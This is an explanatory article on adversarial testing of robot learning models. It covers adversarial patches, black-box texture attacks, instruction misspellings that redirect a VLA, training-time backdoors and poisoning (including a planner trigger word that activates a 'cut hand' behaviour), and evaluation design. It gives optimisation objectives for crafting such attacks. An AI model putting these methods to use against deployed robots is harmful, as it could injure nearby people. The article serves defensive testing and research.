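# Adversarial Testing and Vulnerability Response for Robot Learning Models

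## Robot learning models and the scope of a test

A robot learning model is a neural network that learns to control a robot from data instead of following motion rules that an engineer wrote by hand. Factory arms have long run on fixed programs that move them through stored positions, so an arm misses a part that lies somewhere else. A learned controller computes the arm's motion from camera images, so the arm can handle boxes that were not in the training data. But nobody can tell from the network's weights what the arm will do in a given scene, so engineers have to test it. Adversarial testing is the deliberate search for scenes, instructions and other inputs that make the controller fail. Vulnerability response means repairing the model after such a failure is found, telling the people who run the model, and checking that the repair holds.

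### What the model takes in and puts out

Roboticists use the word policy for the learned function that maps a robot's observations, and often an instruction, to its next actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, their survey of 89 works, write an instruction-following policy as

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t], \qquad A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}].$$

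The observation $o_t$ consists of the images $I_t$ from one or more cameras, the written instruction $\ell_t$ and the robot's state $q_t$, such as its joint angles. The output $A_t$ is an action chunk, which is a block of the next $H$ actions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy of this form. Its developers take a model pretrained on images and text from the web and train it further to output robot actions.

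*When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, into four parts. A vision encoder turns the camera image into vectors. A projector converts those vectors into the format that a language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image and instruction together, and an action head decodes the result into a command, typically seven numbers that cover the gripper's movement, its rotation and whether it opens or closes. The model produces no intermediate result, such as "the bowl is at the left edge", that an engineer could check before the arm moves. The designs that Kadam and Parsa class as hierarchical do produce one, because a high-level model passes a readable subtask or a drawn path to a separate low-level policy.

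Chunks reduce the build-up of small errors, but they also leave stretches of motion that no new image can influence. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in π0.6, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. Each chunk holds 50 actions and covers one second. The robot executes perhaps the first 20 actions, which take 0.4 seconds, before the model computes a new chunk from new images. An arm moving at half a metre per second covers 20 centimetres in that time, which matters if a hand has just entered its path.

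### How a policy learns

In imitation learning, people steer the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records images and actions. Training then adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ so that the recorded actions become as probable as possible given the recorded observations:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(o,A)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(A \mid o)\right],$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations. Xu and colleagues call this the dominant way to train generalist manipulation policies. Its weak point is coverage. A person who demonstrates a task rarely lets the gripper drift ten centimetres off course, so the data hold few examples of how to come back.

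In reinforcement learning, the robot practises a task and receives rewards based on the result. The policy should maximise $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, the only reward is a human supervisor's score at the end of each attempt, 1 for success or 0 for failure. A few hours of this practice raised the success rate on a difficult screw insertion from 20% to 65%. The reward doesn't measure how hard the arm pressed, so an attempt that shoved somebody's elbow aside would still earn the full point if it seated the screw.

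### The closed loop

A robot policy runs in a closed loop: each action changes what the robot observes next, so errors can persist or grow. An image classifier that errs on one photograph starts afresh on the next one, while an arm that has reached five centimetres too far must continue from there. Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, put a bound on this effect. They compare a rollout, which is one complete run of a policy on a task, with a reference rollout from the same starting point. After $K$ rounds of replanning, the distance $\delta_K$ between the two final states satisfies

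$$\delta_K \;\le\; L_u\left(\alpha^{K-1}\epsilon_0 + \alpha^{K-2}\epsilon_1 + \dots + \alpha\,\epsilon_{K-2} + \epsilon_{K-1}\right).$$

Here $\epsilon_k$ is the difference between the two controllers' actions at round $k$, $L_u$ measures how strongly the world responds to an action, and $\alpha$ is the factor by which an existing deviation can grow from one round to the next. With $\alpha = 1.1$ and 30 rounds, a deviation in the first round has a weight of about 16, and one in the last round a weight of 1. The actual deviation can be smaller than this upper bound, since a good policy corrects many of its own errors. The bound still shows why a test on stored images is a poor substitute for complete rollouts, since the test needs to cover the images the robot reaches after its first mistake.

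### Sensors, controller, network and safety functions

The model is one component among several. It receives input from cameras and joint sensors and usually outputs a target position for the gripper or, on a mobile robot, a velocity or waypoint. A conventional controller turns that output into motor currents. Data often crosses a network between the sensors and the controller. Kadam and Parsa collected the hardware that developers report for the main VLAs and found that every model with named hardware runs on a desktop or data-centre processor or in the cloud; small embedded computers on the robot run only the lighter half of split systems. The developers of π0 report 73 milliseconds per chunk on board and 86 over Wi-Fi. Google's Gemini Robotics runs its larger part in the cloud and a smaller decoder on the robot, with an end-to-end delay of about 250 milliseconds. In such a system the wireless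 link is part of the control loop, so anyone who can interfere with the link can interfere with the robot's control.

Robots also have conventional safety functions, which predate learned policies and do not depend on them. For robots that work near people, the industrial robot standard ISO 10218 recognises several, which the machinery-safety company IBF Solutions lists as hand-guided control, speed and separation monitoring (the arm slows or stops as a person comes closer), and power and force limiting (a cap on the power and force of any contact). Engineers keep these functions separate from the model because AI functions cannot yet guarantee the reliability that safe operation needs, which is the starting position of *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production*, a Fraunhofer IKS project for Hitachi. Hardware makers have begun to support this separation. All About Circuits describes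 an Nvidia operating system for robots that can run safety-critical functions in a separate virtual machine from general AI workloads.

A tester therefore has to decide early whether to test the policy alone or the complete robot with its safety functions switched on. The two tests can give opposite results. A policy that drives the gripper towards a bystander fails the first test, but the complete robot may pass the second if its safety functions stop it in time.

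### LIBERO

Many experiments on VLAs take place in a simulator called LIBERO. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced its 130 tasks to study lifelong learning, or whether a robot keeps old skills while it learns new ones. Each task has a written instruction, a starting arrangement of objects, 50 demonstrations by a human operator and a goal defined by logical conditions. For "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the conditions would be that the drawer is open and the bowl is inside. The simulation ends once all conditions hold.

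VLA researchers mostly report results on four suites of ten tasks each. The Spatial suite varies where a bowl stands, the Object suite varies which item the arm must pick up, the Goal suite keeps the scene and changes the goal, and the Long suite strings several actions together. Scores are now near the maximum. Kadam and Parsa list results of 97.1% to 98.6% for recent models, some of which had no pretraining on robot data. These high scores are useful for attack research, because if a policy that normally succeeds 97 times in 100 fails 90 times under attack, there is little doubt that the attack is the cause. They are weak evidence of competence, however, since the goal conditions check only where objects end up and the test scenes closely resemble the training scenes.

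### Crafted inputs, ordinary change and software flaws

A dropped box can have quite different causes, and each belongs to a different professional practice.

Adversarial machine learning deals with inputs that an attacker has crafted, such as a printed pattern in the camera's view or an instruction with a few altered letters. The attacker runs an optimisation to find these inputs, which look harmless to people and almost never arise by chance.

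Robustness testing deals with ordinary change that nobody intended. The sun comes round, a technician bumps the camera, the new table is two centimetres higher, a colleague words the request differently. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed LIBERO scenes in one respect at a time and measured success rates in per cent:

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
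| None | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| Camera position | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 |
| Robot's starting pose | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 |
| Object layout | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8 | 81.5 | 61.0 |

OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA with a second camera on the wrist, which accounts for much of its lead. When the researchers gave a version of the model only the outside view, success under a shifted camera fell from 59.7% to 16.8%. The model's apparent robustness to wording comes partly from the instruction having little effect on its actions. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, success on the Object suite hardly changed. When they named a different item in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the original item. In a test that only paraphrases instructions, this defect would look like robustness.

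Software security deals with flaws in the code and services around the model, such as an inference server that accepts images from any device on the warehouse network, or an update channel that does not verify what it installs. Testers look for these flaws with code review and penetration testing, and the field has its own public identifiers (CVE) and severity scores (CVSS). According to ANSI, the US standards body, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 adds cybersecurity requirements to the extent that they bear on robot safety. Ordinary monitoring of components does not cover crafted inputs, though. The Robot Report points out that the camera, model and controller can all be working properly while the robot acts on manipulated perception.

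Suppose a robot arm misses its target whenever a printed pattern lies on the table. The pattern may exploit the network, or any sheet of paper in that spot might have the same effect. A rollout with a blank sheet of the same size in the same spot distinguishes the two explanations. Without that control, a result reported as an attack may only show that the network is not robust to ordinary changes in the scene.

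### What a scope has to state

The scope of a test begins with a threat model, a statement of who attacks, what they can see and change, and what outcome they want. The usual levels of access are these:

- **White-box:** the attacker holds the model's weights and can calculate how each pixel should change to make the output worse.
- **Black-box:** the attacker has no view of the internals. They either send queries to the model and watch the responses, or develop the attack on a different model that they own and count on it to transfer.
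- **Physical only:** the attacker touches no computer at the site and can only place or alter things in the robot's surroundings.

An attacker may have one of these levels of access while preparing and another during the attack. Someone who has only a printer during the attack may have spent weeks beforehand working with the weights of a public model that the site's model descends from. Lu and colleagues found that, for two such models, a single linear map from one model's visual features accounted for about 65% of the variance in the other's. Keeping the fine-tuned weights secret therefore probably protects a site less than it seems to, and a scope should state the attacker's access at both stages.

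The next entry is what the attacker may alter, and by how much. Lu and colleagues cap the area of their patch and let its position and rotation vary at random. Puthumanaillam and colleagues give a good example of a complete statement for text. The attacker chooses one instruction before the rollout begins, and the robot, scene and policy stay fixed. The instruction must remain close to the original and not mention the attacker's goal. An attack succeeds only if the robot reaches that goal and fails the original task.

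Their success rates also depend on the baseline, because they cover only episodes in which the policy completed both the original task and the attacker's task when asked openly. For OpenVLA, the attack succeeded in 91.8% of those episodes. But OpenVLA could do the attacker's task on open request in only 69.4% of all episodes, so the attack's success rate across all episodes is at most about 64%. The higher figure measures the strength of the attack and the lower one measures the robot's exposure. Either can easily be misread if a report omits its denominator.

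Finally, the tester should set the pass criterion before the first rollout. A rate is suitable for ordinary change, because conditions vary more or less at random and a sample can be used to estimate how often a bad event occurs. If the event does not occur in 200 random rollouts, its true rate is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. This reasoning fails for an attacker, who picks the worst conditions instead of drawing them at random. For crafted inputs, the tester should report the result as "no input within these limits caused the event, after a search of this size", and the criterion should include the size of the search.

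### Task failure and harm

Attack papers commonly report the loss of task success. This is easy to measure, since LIBERO supplies it automatically, and it shows that an attacker can influence the robot. But it is a poor measure of danger. Under LIBERO's conditions, an arm fails if it misses the bowl but succeeds if it puts the bowl in its place, even if it strikes and injures a person on the way.

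Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, measured how often policies complete a task but break a safety limit. They left the LIBERO tasks unchanged and added limits on contact force (200 newtons), the displacement of objects not involved in the task (5 millimetres), the tilt of a carried object, joint torque and a few other quantities. Fifteen policies had success rates above 90%, and each broke at least one limit in 18% to 28% of its rollouts. Across 18,000 rollouts, comprising all the LIBERO runs and those of four policies on kitchen tasks in a second simulator, 22% of successes and 58% of failures broke a limit.

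These rates measure violations of safety limits, not injuries. A salt shaker that moves six millimetres counts as a violation, and the simulated scenes contain no people. The 200-newton limit comes from a specification for contact between robots and humans, but Fan and colleagues apply it to contact with furniture and objects. On one kitchen task, every successful rollout of every policy broke a limit, which suggests a problem with the task or the threshold more than with the policies. The simulator also smooths short, hard impacts, so the recorded forces may be too low. Even with these reservations, a success rate near 100% does not show whether a policy completed its tasks safely. In a small trial on a real arm, 4 of the 26 successful runs were also unsafe.

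Task failure does not track harm from the other side either. Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, sorted every rollout in their simulated scenarios by success and by safety:

| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% |

ACT, an older imitation-learning policy, fails about 1.3 times as often as OpenVLA-OFT but fails unsafely about 2.5 times as often. An attack on a single policy could likewise cause a modest rise in failures that hides a large rise in dangerous ones. Conversely, an attack that freezes the arm reduces task success to zero but may hurt nobody, although an arm frozen while holding a heavy load over a walkway could still injure someone.

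A test should therefore report at least three measures separately, without combining them into one score. *Task success* is the share of rollouts that reach the goal. *Contact force* is the peak force in newtons on a person or, in practice, on an instrumented dummy. It needs fast sampling, because Fan and colleagues found that excursions above the force limit in LIBERO typically last a single control step. *Entry into a forbidden zone* records whether any part of the arm or its load crossed a boundary, and for how long. In one successful rollout that Lyu and colleagues analyzed, the arm spent 62% of the time inside at least one hazard margin, which a yes-or-no record would reduce to a single event. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) similarly separates measures for robots that navigate by written instruction, and reports contact counts for both successful and failed runs.

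### An example: a warehouse arm that unpacks boxes

Consider a fixed arm that moves goods from incoming boxes into a tote. It has one camera overhead and one on the wrist. A VLA runs on a workstation in the next room, and the warehouse system sends it instructions over the local network. Workers bring new boxes from the left and pass within arm's reach. A floor scanner, independent of the cameras, slows the arm when someone approaches and stops it when they come too close.

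The obvious attacker is anyone who can send a box. The entries below are examples, and a real site would base its limits on its own risk assessment.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker's aim | Make the arm move towards the workers' side |
| Access in preparation | Weights of the public base model; no queries to the site's own model |
| Access during the attack | Physical only: the outside of one box |
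| May alter | One printed label, up to 10 by 10 centimetres, anywhere on the box |
| Stays fixed | Instruction, lighting, cameras, network, software |
| Baseline | 300 rollouts with a bare box and 300 with an ordinary shipping label of the same size |
| Search | 50 label designs with 20 rollouts each, then 300 new rollouts for each of the five worst |
| Pass: task success | Worst label no more than 5 points below the ordinary label |
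| Pass: contact force | Never above the limit for the body region that the dummy represents |
| Pass: forbidden zone | No entry to the workers' side while the dummy stands there |

New rollouts for the five worst labels reduce the effect of luck, since the most harmful of 50 designs after 20 rollouts each will look worse than it is. The sample size of 300 is a compromise. With a baseline near 95%, chance moves the difference between two samples of that size by about 3.5 points in either direction, so a drop of 5 points is just large enough to detect.

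Every rollout should run with the floor scanner recording in one of two modes. In the first, the scanner can stop the arm, as in normal operation. In the second, used with only the dummy in the cell, it logs when it would have stopped the arm but lets the motion continue. Comparing the two modes shows how much of the robot's safety comes from the policy and how much from the scanner. In this cell, most of it will have to come from the scanner. Even if none of the 300 rollouts with a given label leads to an entry, the true rate for that label could still be close to 1%, which is too high to keep a worker safe at a station that unpacks a thousand boxes a day.

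Ordinary change and software flaws each need a separate scope. The scope for ordinary change has no attacker. Testers vary the light between a dark winter morning and direct sun, the table height by a few centimetres, and the wording of the instruction, including instructions that name a different item. They judge the results as rates. The software scope covers the workstation, the link to the warehouse system and the update channel. Its attacker has a laptop on the local network and doesn't need a printed label.

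## Attacking the camera image, the instruction and the training data

The printed label in the warehouse example would be an adversarial patch, a pattern optimised to mislead a model when it appears in the camera's view. The attacker finds the pattern by running a search on a copy of the model or a related model. A similar search can find wording for the written instruction that misleads the model. Someone with access to the training process can skip the search and build the weakness into the model.

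### How to compute a patch

A program pastes a candidate picture into recorded camera images, runs the model on them and measures how much the picture damages the predicted actions. It then changes the pixels slightly to increase the damage, and repeats this thousands of times. Lu and colleagues write the pasting step as

$$\tilde{x} = (1 - M_T)\odot x + M_T \odot R(\delta; T).$$

Here $x$ is the camera image, $\delta$ is the patch and $T$ is a random placement. $R(\delta;T)$ is the patch after the program has shifted, rotated and skewed it. The mask $M_T$ equals 1 where the patch covers the image and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker wants the patch

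$$\delta^\star \in \arg\max_{S(\delta)<\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,T}\left[J(\tilde{x};\pi)\right],$$

where $S(\delta)$ is the patch's area, $\rho$ is the largest area allowed and $J$ is the damage to the output of the policy $\pi$. The average over images and placements makes the patch usable. A pattern tuned to one image would stop working once the arm moved, whereas a pattern that does damage on average across many images and angles can lie on the table for a whole task. Such a patch is "universal".

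The damage measure $J$ has to suit a robot. OpenVLA divides the range of each of its seven action numbers into 256 bins and picks one bin per number. A standard attack on an image classifier would push the model into any wrong bin, but the neighbouring bin differs by only about 0.007, and the arm would move almost as before. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, therefore designed three objectives that take the size or direction of the movement into account. One takes the model's probability-weighted average for each action number, $y_i^{\text{soft}}$, and pulls it towards whichever end of the range lies farther from the correct value:

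$$\min_\delta \sum_i \left(y_i^{\text{soft}} - y_i^{\text{far}}\right)^2.$$

Another turns the movement away from the correct direction. The last steers the model towards action values the attacker has chosen, such as no movement along one axis.

OpenVLA failed in 23.5% of LIBERO rollouts without a patch, 28.3% with a patch of random noise, and 100% with the strongest optimised patch. The standard classifier attack caused failures in over 99% of rollouts when Wang and colleagues made the patch on a version of OpenVLA trained in the same simulator. The size-aware objective had a larger advantage when they made the patch on a model trained on real-world recordings and then tested the patch in LIBERO. In that test, the classifier attack caused failures in 78.8% of rollouts, while the size-aware objective still caused failures in 100%.

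Several of the patches came to resemble the joints of a robot arm. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on too few robots and camera angles, and so learned to rely on what the arm looks like. If that's right, the patch may work as a decoy arm. That reliance would also explain why such a patch does less damage to a model with different training.

### Attacks without the model's weights

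The method above requires the model's weights. An attacker who sees only the predicted actions has to estimate how each pixel affects them. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, did so for a textured ball with a radius of 3 centimetres. Their program flips a coin for every colour value in the texture, to raise or lower it slightly, and runs the policy once with this change $\Delta$ and once with its opposite:

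$$\nabla_P L \approx \frac{L(P + c\Delta) - L(P - c\Delta)}{2c}\,\Delta^{-1}.$$

$P$ is the texture, $c$ is the size of the change and $L$ is the quantity to minimise, which combines task failure, deviation from the normal path, jerky motion and a penalty for a conspicuous texture. Two runs are enough to estimate roughly which way to change each of the 49,152 colour values. The optimisation took about a week on one data-centre processor.

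Yang and colleagues tested the ball on π0 and on RDT, a 1.2-billion-parameter model for two-armed robots. They report that it reduced average task success by 31.2% to 39.9%. Their results for the 13 individual tasks confirm that these are percentage points. On a tidy desktop, π0's average fell from about 77% to 37% and RDT's from about 60% to 27%. With random lighting, materials and stray objects, both averages fell from roughly a third to about 2%. The ball therefore eliminated about half of the models' successes in tidy scenes and about 95% in cluttered ones.

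The experiment lacks a plain ball as a control, which matters because rearranging objects alone lowered π0's score by about 24 points in the LIBERO-Plus tests. Another experiment partly fills this gap. When Yang and colleagues optimised the texture only for jerky motion, the ball lowered the policies' scores by 8 to 12 points. Since a ball with a less effective texture had such a small effect, most of the drop in the full attack probably comes from the texture.

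Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) made patches that look like ordinary pictures in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. They used a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in small steps. Their program adds noise to a harmless picture, and the generator restores it. After each step, the program nudges the half-restored picture to bring the robot's predicted action closer to a chosen one, such as standing still, while the generator keeps the picture looking close to natural. Without the robot model's weights, the program finds the direction of each nudge by trying 2,048 random variants and comparing the predicted actions.

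Their tests included the control that Yang and colleagues left out, a natural picture that nobody had optimised. These are OpenVLA's failure rates in per cent:

| Patch | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 11.6 | 20.8 | 46.3 | 23.5 |
| Ordinary picture | 27.0 | 38.0 | 26.0 | 67.0 | 39.5 |
| Optimised from predicted actions | 100.0 | 96.0 | 68.0 | 80.0 | 86.0 |
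| Optimised with the weights | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Han and colleagues count every failed rollout as an attack success, so a robot with no patch in view has an attack success rate of 23.5%. On the Long suite, any picture in the same spot would have produced 67 of the 80 percentage points. The Object suite is more convincing, with a rate of 38% for an arbitrary picture and 96% for the adversarial patch. Han and colleagues also measured how often the robot took the action they had chosen. Under the attack based on predicted actions, it did so in 67.3% of all steps, compared with 25.0% in normal operation, so the patch mostly worked as designed.

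Making each patch takes about 204,800 queries. π0 needs 73 milliseconds to produce a chunk on board, so the queries would take over four hours of uninterrupted access. An operator who logs requests to the inference server should notice some 200,000 requests with the same few scenes.

Lu and colleagues built their attack for someone who cannot query the target at all and has to rely on transfer. Their patch pushes the visual features of a borrowed model as far as possible from their normal values, and they prove a lower bound on what then happens in the target:

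$$\|\Delta g\|_2 \;\ge\; \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta z\|_2 - \varepsilon.$$

$\Delta z$ is the shift in the borrowed model's features and $\Delta g$ is the shift in the target's. $A$ is a linear map from one set of features to the other, $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which it stretches any direction, and the map's error is at most $\varepsilon$. When the models are closely related, a large shift in one forces a shift in the other. When they are unrelated, $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ may be close to zero, in which case the bound doesn't guarantee any shift.

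Their success rates, in per cent, fit this picture:

| Target | No patch | Patch made on OpenVLA trained in LIBERO | Patch made on OpenVLA trained on real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 98.25 | 5.75 | 40.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | 97.0 | 43.5 | 61.5 |
| π0 | 92.0 | 86.0 | 83.5 |

OpenVLA-OFT is derived from OpenVLA, but π0 is not. Han and colleagues tried the same attack on π0-FAST, a relative of π0, and measured a failure rate of 26.0%, against 20.8% with an ordinary picture. Transfer is therefore a serious threat within a family of models, but so far a weak one between families.

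Lu and colleagues also added one term that draws the model's attention to the patch and another that makes the patch resemble words such as "put" or "left". Removing either term changed the target's success by one or two points, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 400 rollouts per figure. Removing the feature-shift objective changed success by 24 points, so that is the part a tester should reproduce.

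### Why a lasting error is worse than noise

A robot looks at the scene again several times a second, so one might expect it to correct a misleading image. Whether it can depends on how the error behaves over time. Suppose that a gripper moves along a line and that $x$ is its distance from the target in centimetres. The camera measures $x + d$, where $d$ is an error, and at each step the arm closes a fraction $k$ of the measured distance:

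$$x' = x - k(x + d).$$

If $d$ is constant, the measured distance $e = x + d$ follows $e' = (1-k)e$. For any $k$ between 0 and 2, it shrinks to zero and the arm comes to rest at $x = -d$. An error of 2 centimetres therefore leaves the gripper 2 centimetres off target, and nothing in the loop indicates a problem because the measured distance is zero.

Now suppose that $d$ is independent noise, drawn afresh at each step with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The variance $v$ of the gripper's position settles where $v = (1-k)^2 v + k^2\sigma^2$, which gives

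$$\sqrt{v} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{k}{2-k}}.$$

With $\sigma = 2$ centimetres, the spread is about 1.15 centimetres for $k = 0.5$ and 0.46 centimetres for $k = 0.1$. The average position is correct in both cases. This damping requires $k$ below 1, because an arm that overshoots at every step amplifies the noise. A slow controller can average out noise, but not the error from a patch that shifts every image in the same direction.

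When the patch is visible also matters. After $n$ steps with a constant error, the gripper has moved a fraction $1-(1-k)^n$ of the full shift, which is 94% after four steps at $k = 0.5$. It recovers just as quickly once the patch leaves the view. A patch therefore does the most damage if it is in view just before the gripper closes, so Yang and colleagues gave late deviations more weight in their optimisation.

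The example simplifies a great deal. A real patch causes an error that changes with the viewpoint, and a patch that freezes the arm acts more like $k = 0$ than like a shift. The example also doesn't explain why the random-noise patch of Wang and colleagues had so little effect. A printed noise pattern also stays the same from image to image, so its error can last too, but this one was weak because nobody had optimised it.

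### A few wrong letters in the instruction

The instruction also stays the same throughout a rollout, and the policy reads it again every time it computes new actions. Puthumanaillam and colleagues used this to send the robot to a different goal. In one example, the instruction is "put the bowl on the stove" and the attacker wants the bowl on the plate. The altered instruction misspells "stove" as "staove".

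Their search scores misspelled instructions against the policy's own actions. The program first runs the policy with the original instruction, then with an open request for the attacker's task. For each image from these runs, it records what the policy would do under each instruction. It then scores each misspelled candidate by whether the resulting actions are closer to those for the attacker's task than to those for the original one. The program tests the best candidates in complete rollouts and adds the images from those rollouts to the collection for the next round. It needs these images because a misspelling changes the arm's path, which produces images that neither of the first two runs contained.

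The attack succeeded in over 90% of eligible episodes for seven of nine models, and success rates ranged from 82.8% for VLA-0 to 97.5% for π0.5. It required changing 3.4 characters on average. Puthumanaillam and colleagues traced the effect inside π0.5 to the altered word for the destination. When they restored the model's internal values for the pieces of that word, the first actions no longer pointed to the attacker's goal. Restoring the values for "put" or "bowl" had little effect.

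The search and the final check use the same episode, with the same starting positions and, for models that sample their actions, a fixed random seed. The rates therefore show that a harmful misspelling exists for nearly every eligible episode, but not that any one misspelling would keep working as boxes arrive in different positions.

The results are also hard to reconcile with Fei and colleagues' tests, in which OpenVLA-OFT largely ignored the instruction on the Object suite. Puthumanaillam and colleagues report that on the same suite it completed the attacker's task in 97.2% of episodes when they openly requested it. Different model versions or a different choice of alternative tasks might explain the discrepancy, but neither paper settles the question. *FlowHijack* (2026), which attacks VLAs through their training, reports preliminary results closer to those of Fei and colleagues, with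 vision dominating and small changes to the text having less effect. A tester can check a particular policy in an afternoon by openly requesting another task in the same scene. If the arm carries on with the old task, a misspelling is unlikely to redirect it.

Robots with a short list of tasks can use a simple defence. Puthumanaillam and colleagues replaced each instruction with the nearest entry on a list of validated commands before passing it to π0.5. Attack success on the Goal suite fell from 95.1% to 7.4%, and the policy kept 94.2% of its normal success. A spelling checker only reduced attack success to 31.8%, and removing punctuation only reduced it to 58.3%. The warehouse arm could go further and accept only a task number. A household robot meant to understand free-form speech would lose much of its purpose if it were limited to such a list.

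### Backdoors in the training data

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when a trigger, such as a particular object or word, is present. The attacker must be able to influence the training, but does not need to search for a working attack at the site or have access to the robot after delivery.

In *BadVLA* (2025) the attacker runs the training, as a company that fine-tunes models for customers would. The attack has two stages. The first changes only the vision part $f$ of the model and minimises

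$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|f(x_i) - f_{\text{ref}}(x_i)\|^2 \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i \|f(x_i^{\text{trig}}) - f(x_i)\|^2.$$

The first term keeps the features of normal images $x_i$ equal to those of the original model $f_{\text{ref}}$. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, pushes the features of the same images with the trigger, $x_i^{\text{trig}}$, far from the normal ones. The second stage freezes the vision part and trains the rest of the model on clean data only. Because the rest of the model is never trained on the features that the trigger produces, the arm moves incoherently whenever the trigger is in view.

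A backdoored OpenVLA model with a red mug as its trigger succeeded 95% to 100% of the time on the four LIBERO suites when the mug was absent, and 0% to 5% when it was present. An untampered model succeeded in 93% to 97% of rollouts with the mug in view, so the mug alone did not cause the failures. An acceptance test without the mug would have missed the backdoor. Further tests indicate that the backdoor survives fine-tuning, which matters for any site that downloads a base model and adapts it.

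Poisoning the data alone is harder. *BadVLA* also tested the standard method, which pairs images containing the trigger with random actions and adds them to the training set. The resulting model completed no tasks, with or without the trigger, so nobody would have deployed it. *TrapVLA* (2026) instead uses a program to alter expert demonstrations so that the gripper arrives at a chosen distance from the object, and pairs them with a harmless phrase at the start of the instruction, such as "Based on the task description,". Coherent wrong demonstrations are probably easier for the model to learn than random actions, and the attacker can choose how the robot fails.

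*FlowHijack* argues that an attacker could not easily add trigger words to a user's instruction undetected, and instead uses the state of the scene as the trigger, such as an upside-down cup or an open drawer. This argument holds for a nonsense word but is weaker for the phrase in *TrapVLA*, which might come from an ordinary text template in the warehouse software.

A research group at Binghamton University demonstrated trigger words in the language model that plans a robot's steps. In *MuTRAP* (2025), the planner works normally until the instruction contains a word such as "herical", which activates a behaviour labelled "cut hand". The attack succeeded every time with this trigger. It is easier to catch an attack in a planner than in a VLA, because a planner produces a readable list of steps that a second program or a person can check before the robot moves. The same work includes PROTEA,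 a defence for such planners. For VLAs, *TrustVLA* (2026) searches the image for a compact region that sets off the misbehaviour and paints over it, and the policy then resumes its task. This method suits a sticker or a coloured block but not a phrase in the instruction, and painting over an open drawer could remove something the task needs.

### How realistic the attacks are

Many of the high figures come from a patch that is large in the camera's view. The patch of Lu and colleagues covers 50 by 50 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, or 5% of its area. If an overhead camera sees a square metre of table, that is a sheet 22 centimetres wide. The label in the warehouse example may be at most 10 by 10 centimetres, or 1% of that view. Han and colleagues found only modest effects up to 1%, even when the attacker had the model's weights, but 77% failures at 2% and 99% at 5%. Lu and colleagues found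 a more gradual change with a transferred patch. The target model's success rate was 80% when the patch covered 3% of the image, 62% at 5% and 21% at 10%.

A small label may still be unsafe, because it takes up more of a wrist camera's image as the gripper approaches. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the ball reduced success by 16 to 21 points when it was visible only to the wrist cameras and by 12 to 15 when it was visible only to the overhead camera. Having two wrist cameras may explain some of the difference.

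The simulated patch tests also favor the attacker because the program pastes the patch over the finished image, so the gripper can never pass in front of it and no shadow falls on it. Wang and colleagues and Lu and colleagues also chose patch positions in advance that hid neither objects nor the robot. In the result tables of these two papers and of Han and colleagues, "physical" refers to patches made on a model trained on real-world recordings, but the rollouts still take place in LIBERO.

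Actual robot trials are much scarcer:

| Work | Attack | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Printed patch | 100, across three tasks | Attack success just over 43% |
| Lu and colleagues | Printed patch from another model | Three tasks, repeated three times | All attempts failed |
| Yang and colleagues | Textured ball | Five tasks, number of attempts not stated | Success down 25.6 points (RDT) and 31.8 points (π0) |
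| Han and colleagues | Natural-looking printed patch | One task | Arm froze with the patch in view and resumed without it |
| Puthumanaillam and colleagues | Altered instruction | 20 tasks, 15 attempts per condition | Success on the original task collapsed |

Wang and colleagues used a single fixed camera, as did Han and colleagues, and this is the easiest case for a patch. The main text of Wang and colleagues gives no failure rate for the same arm without the patch, so it's unclear how much of the 43% the patch caused. Han and colleagues present little data, but when they put the patch into view, removed it and put it back, the arm stopped and started accordingly, which would be hard to explain by chance. For planners, the *Demo Videos of MuTRAP* show a real robot carrying out one malicious plan and one benign one. These results show that the attacks can work on hardware, but they don't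 give a reliable rate for any particular site, and most of the rates count failed tasks, not harm.

Model access probably affects an attack's success more than any other factor. The attacker in the warehouse example has the weights of the public base model but cannot query the site's own version. In the closest experiment, a patch developed on OpenVLA trained on real recordings and covering 5% of the image reduced OpenVLA-OFT's task success from 97% to 61.5%. That would be a costly disruption for a warehouse, but it is far from the 100% failure in the white-box results. If the site's model came from an unrelated family, the π0 figures suggest a drop of less than ten percentage points.

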